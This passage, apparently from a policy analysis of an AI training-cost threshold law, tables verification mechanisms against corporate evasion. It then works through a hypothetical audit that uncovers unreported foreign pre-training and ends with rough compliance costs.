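| Confirmation by suppliers, and a yearly list of customers above $25 million | Undeclared runs; use of several suppliers | Foreign cloud companies and chips that the developer owns |
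| Audit when an exemption depends on exclusions | Doubtful exclusions; shared chips | Runs that leave no trace in the records the auditor sees |
| Protection for all staff and contractors who report a false cost | Deliberate evasion, including abroad | A secret that only a few loyal employees know |

The statement would identify a teacher model, but the law's distillation rule would determine whether that model's cost counted. To cover training abroad, the law would also need the requirement, discussed earlier, that a foreign developer appoint a local agent and keep copies of its cost records in the country.

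Suppose a company plans to use 41 million H100 hours on a new model when the official price is $2.95 per hour. The compute is worth $121 million, so the company gives notice before it starts. In a later statement, it counts only the 32 million hours used for the main run and reinforcement learning, worth $94 million, leaves out 9 million hours of experiments, and claims to be exempt. Because the total with experiments included is above $100 million, the claim triggers an audit.

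The suppliers confirm all 41 million hours. The engineers on the audit team then notice that the main run began from saved weights that no run in the statement produced. They ask about the weights and learn that a subsidiary in Malaysia had spent 6 million hours training them, using a local cloud company. The counted total rises to 38 million hours, or $112 million, and the company is covered.

Under the assumptions above, the notice, the statement and the audit would have cost this company about $227,000. If complying with the law would have cost it $300,000, claiming an exemption would have saved it very little, even if the auditors had agreed that it was exempt. A company that expected compliance to cost $1.5 million would have more reason to claim an exemption and pay for the audit.
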